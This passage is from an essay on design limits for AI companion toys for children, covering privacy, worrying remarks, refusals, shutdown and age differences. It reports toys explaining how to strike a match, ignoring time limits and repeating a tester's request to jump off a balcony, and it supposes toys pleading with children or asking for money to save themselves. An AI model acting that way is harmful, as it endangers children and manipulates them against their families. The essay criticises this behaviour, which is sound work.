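Sending parents every transcript is also a bad rule. A nine-year-old who is furious with her mother should be able to say so without her mother reading it that evening. She may stop saying what she thinks if she knows her mother gets the transcripts, and sending them without her knowledge is spying.

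Sometimes the parent who holds the account is the danger. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a BBC test in which Curio's Grem was asked how to run away from home and steered the conversation towards adults. This is usually sensible, but some children who ask want to get away from an adult at home. The toy should therefore suggest "a grown-up you trust, like a teacher" rather than assume that the trusted adult is a parent.

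The simplest way to protect a child's privacy is to store less. If the company deletes what a child says when the conversation ends, nobody can read it later. Parents could still see how long she used the toy and what kinds of games she played. American law lets parents review what a company has collected from a child under 13. A company therefore can't promise to hide a transcript from them, but it can avoid keeping one.

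Deleting conversations leaves parents without a record when they suspect that the toy said something terrible. The company could keep the toy's side of the conversation for a few days, but this would often reveal what the child said.

A toy should also protect other people's secrets. An always-on toy such as Curio's Grok records visitors as well as the child. In one of the comic strips by Dangol's team, a child tells a toy about a friend's mean comment, and the toy mentions it while the two children are playing together. A toy can't reliably tell who is in the room, so it can ask about a wobbly tooth but shouldn't bring up a quarrel, an accident or a fear unless the child does first.

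The toy should promise only as much privacy as its system provides, and should explain the limits before the child confides in it. When she asks, "Can you keep a secret?", it could answer, "Not really. Grown-ups can sometimes find out what you tell me. If it's a worry, tell a grown-up you trust. If it's a surprise, whisper it to a teddy that can't talk."

An app for a thirteen-year-old can be more exact about privacy. It might say that it doesn't show conversations to parents but will alert an adult if someone seems to be in serious danger, as long as both statements are true.

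### What to do about a worrying remark

When a child says something alarming, the software can determine, in order, whether she is pretending, whether anyone is in danger now, who should know, and what to say to her. If it can't tell whether she is pretending, it must still check for danger without delay.

An AI companion also has to check that it heard the child correctly. In the BBC test, a reporter asked Doubao, a £75 plush toy sold for children as young as three, to define the word "sexual". It apparently misheard and replied, "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with killing you." It then told the reporter to call the emergency services. If a remark is unclear, the toy should first ask the child to repeat it, to avoid introducing a frightening idea.

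Suppose a girl stirs a pot and tells her AI bear, "I put poison in your soup. Drink it!" She is almost certainly pretending, but she may be using a real liquid as a prop. If the bear asks whether this is a game, she could truthfully say yes while holding a bottle of bleach. A better question is "Ooh, what did you put in it?", which lets the bear check for danger without stopping the game.

When a child offers an AI toy bear a drink and says it's mud and dragon spit, the bear can slurp, groan and ask for a magic cure, and it doesn't need to tell anyone. But if she says it's the blue stuff from under the sink, which could be a cleaning product, the bear should end the game, say, "Stop. Don't drink it. Get a grown-up now," and alert her parents.

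Whether a child is pretending matters less when she asks "Where are the matches?", because she could use the answer outside the game. In PIRG's tests, Kumma explained how to strike a match and only then warned against playing with matches alone and suggested talking about fireflies.

If a child asks where the matches are or how to light one, an AI toy should not tell her. It can say, "I don't help with matches, because they can burn you. A grown-up can help. What do you need them for?" If she wants candles for a pretend cake, she and the toy can pretend to light them with a magic word. One question doesn't justify alerting a parent, but if she says she is holding a match, the toy should tell her to put it down and fetch an adult, and it should also alert a parent.

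A child who says "Nobody likes me" may be speaking for a pretend character, such as a bear, in which case the toy can answer within the story. If she means herself, the toy shouldn't say "I like you!", because that claims a feeling and offers the toy as a substitute for people. It also shouldn't insist that everyone likes her, which may not be true. It could say, "That sounds lonely. Did something happen today?" After she answers, it can ask which grown-up she might tell and help her practise what to say.

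A child can decide who should know about one bad playtime. An adult needs to know if she says that someone is hurting her or that she wants to hurt herself, or if she repeats the same sad thing for weeks. The toy should first tell her that it is getting help, and it should not automatically alert an adult she has named as the danger. The company needs trained people who can contact child protection services about abuse at home. A company that can't provide this shouldn't suggest that its toy protects children.

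A companion program can't notice that a child has been sad for weeks if it forgets everything she says. It could instead keep only a count of her sad remarks, but even a count is sensitive information. Parents and teachers are better placed to notice that she is unhappy, so for young children it seems wiser to keep no count.

The toy also needs to check what it says when it is repeating someone else's words. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that one toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. An older brother could easily try the same thing as a joke.

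### Refusing without spoiling the game

A good refusal is short, doesn't criticize the child and gives her something to do next. When Curio's toy Grok refused to arm its imaginary Norse warriors, it told the tester, "Let's stick to using our imaginations and make-believe." The tone was friendly, but the tester was already playing make-believe. The toy could have offered a sword made of ice, since an imaginary sword can't hurt anyone.

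Miko 3 did better when a tester asked if God was real. It replied that a human could give "a better answer than I can", which acknowledged the toy's limits and left the subject to the family. A companion should also refer a child to her family when she asks how babies are made. "Good question! Ask your grown-up to tell you about it" does this without making her feel that she has said something dirty.

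Refusing too often also causes problems. A child who gets only refusals may stop asking questions or look for answers from a less careful source. A toy that treats every pretend monster as a threat is also a poor playmate, and parents who get false alarms soon learn to ignore real ones.

A filter can produce many false alarms even if it is rarely wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless remarks and a child makes 50 remarks a day. Her parents would get about 180 false alarms a year. If she also made one truly dangerous remark that year and the filter caught it, fewer than 1% of the alerts would be real. If a follow-up question such as "What did you put in it?" cleared up 95% of the false alarms, about nine would remain. This is why the toy should usually ask before it alerts anyone.

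### Letting the toy go quiet

Winnicott described how a silent toy can gradually lose its meaning for a child, and a talking toy shouldn't prevent this. If a child uses her talking bear less, the bear shouldn't say that it has missed her or bring up old adventures to win her back. As she gets older, it could also let her make up more of its lines by asking "What does Bear say?" and letting her answer. Nobody has shown that this makes a toy easier to outgrow, but it gives her practice in playing without the toy's voice.

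Losing a companion suddenly can hurt. Psychiatric Times notes that users report grief when an app closes, and that when Character.AI restricted under-18s, young users wrote on forums about "losing the only 'person' who listens". People who post in distress may not be typical, but the risk is serious enough to plan for. A company should state at the time of sale how long it will run the service, and set aside money to run it for perhaps three months after announcing its closure.

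If a company plans to shut down an AI companion, it should tell parents before the child finds out. They can then tell a small child, "Bear's voice will stop on Friday. After that you can do the voice." The company should let the family keep the character's name and stories, then delete everything else. It shouldn't have the toy ask for money to save itself.

Updates can also take away part of a companion. Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that "the bear you buy in November may change by February." Companies should notify families before changing a toy's character and, where possible, let them keep the old one. Urgent safety fixes can't wait for this, but companies can explain them afterwards.

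The toy should still be worth having after it stops speaking. A soft toy with a removable speaker, such as Grok or Kumma, can become an ordinary soft toy, but a plastic robot with a blank screen is less useful as a toy. Parents can test this early by turning the voice off some evenings. If the toy breaks, they should ask the child before moving its voice to another toy, since she may not accept the new one as the same friend.

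### Different ages and needs

Common Sense Media advises against AI toys for the youngest children, so the first column below is for families who use one anyway. The differences between age groups in the table are judgements that no study has tested.

| Limit | Age four | Age eight | Age thirteen | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | Adult sets the time; toy stops at any ordinary phrase | Child gets a warning before the last turn | Teenager helps set the time | Experiments with adults on goodbyes; precaution on time |
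| Memory | Character and current story only | Child can ask what it remembers and erase it | Teenager chooses what to keep | Children's reactions to forgetful toys; precaution on personal facts |
| Secrets | "Grown-ups can find out" | Explains who can see what | States exactly when it would alert someone | How the products handle data; precaution on alerts |
| Danger | Alerts an adult and says "Get a grown-up now" | Same, with a reason | Also offers a crisis line | Precaution |
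| Romance and selling | Never | Never | Never | Teenagers' complaints and product tests; otherwise precaution |

A lonely child may enjoy an AI companion more than most children do, and may also be at greater risk of harm from it. In Children and Screens' *AI Companions and Kids* (2025), the psychologist Anne Maheux describes a possible loop in which anxious young people avoid others, turn to a chatbot and become more anxious because they never face what they fear, though she says there is very little research on this. A sensible precaution is to keep social practice with the companion short and use it to prepare the child to talk to a real person. The toy could help a boy rehearse "Can I play too?" a couple of times, then suggest that he ask another child tomorrow.

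Autistic children vary widely, so parents and children should be able to adjust these limits. Psychiatric Times suggests that companion apps can offer a safe place to practise conversation, but cites no trial with autistic children. Some children may prefer the same closing words every time, a countdown before a session ends, and plain statements instead of hints. Unannounced changes to the toy's character could especially upset a child who relies on routine.

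A bereaved child might ask her AI bear to be Grandma. An expert cited by Murray and colleagues says three seconds of recording is enough to copy a voice. The bear should still decline, because it would be making up things Grandma never said. It could reply, "I can't be Grandma, but I can hold the phone while you talk to her." The child can then supply Grandma's side herself, as she would with a silent toy. This refusal is also a precaution, and a counsellor who knows the child might advise something different.

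### Whether parents should set the limits

Many parents would object that these decisions belong to them. Families disagree about bedtimes, religion and how to talk about death, and a company in another country doesn't know their child. *AI-Powered Teddy Bears for Kids Are Here* (Prada, 2026) describes an essay by Australian researchers who call for stronger safeguards rather than bans. They also want parents and companies to supervise children and teach them about the technology.

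The objection is right about bedtimes, subjects and how much the toy remembers. Parents should be able to change all of these through settings that don't require technical knowledge. The objection is weaker where parents can't see what is happening. A mother in the kitchen won't hear a toy plead with her son upstairs, and a time limit doesn't help if the toy ignores it, as Miko 3 did. Parents also can't be the only safeguard when a child is afraid of one of them.

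Makers should build in a few limits that no setting can remove, including bans on pleading, romance, sales talk and false promises of secrecy. Parents can decide most other limits, but they shouldn't be able to use the companion to deceive their child. If a company lets a father read his eleven-year-old daughter's conversations, the companion should tell her so before she starts talking.
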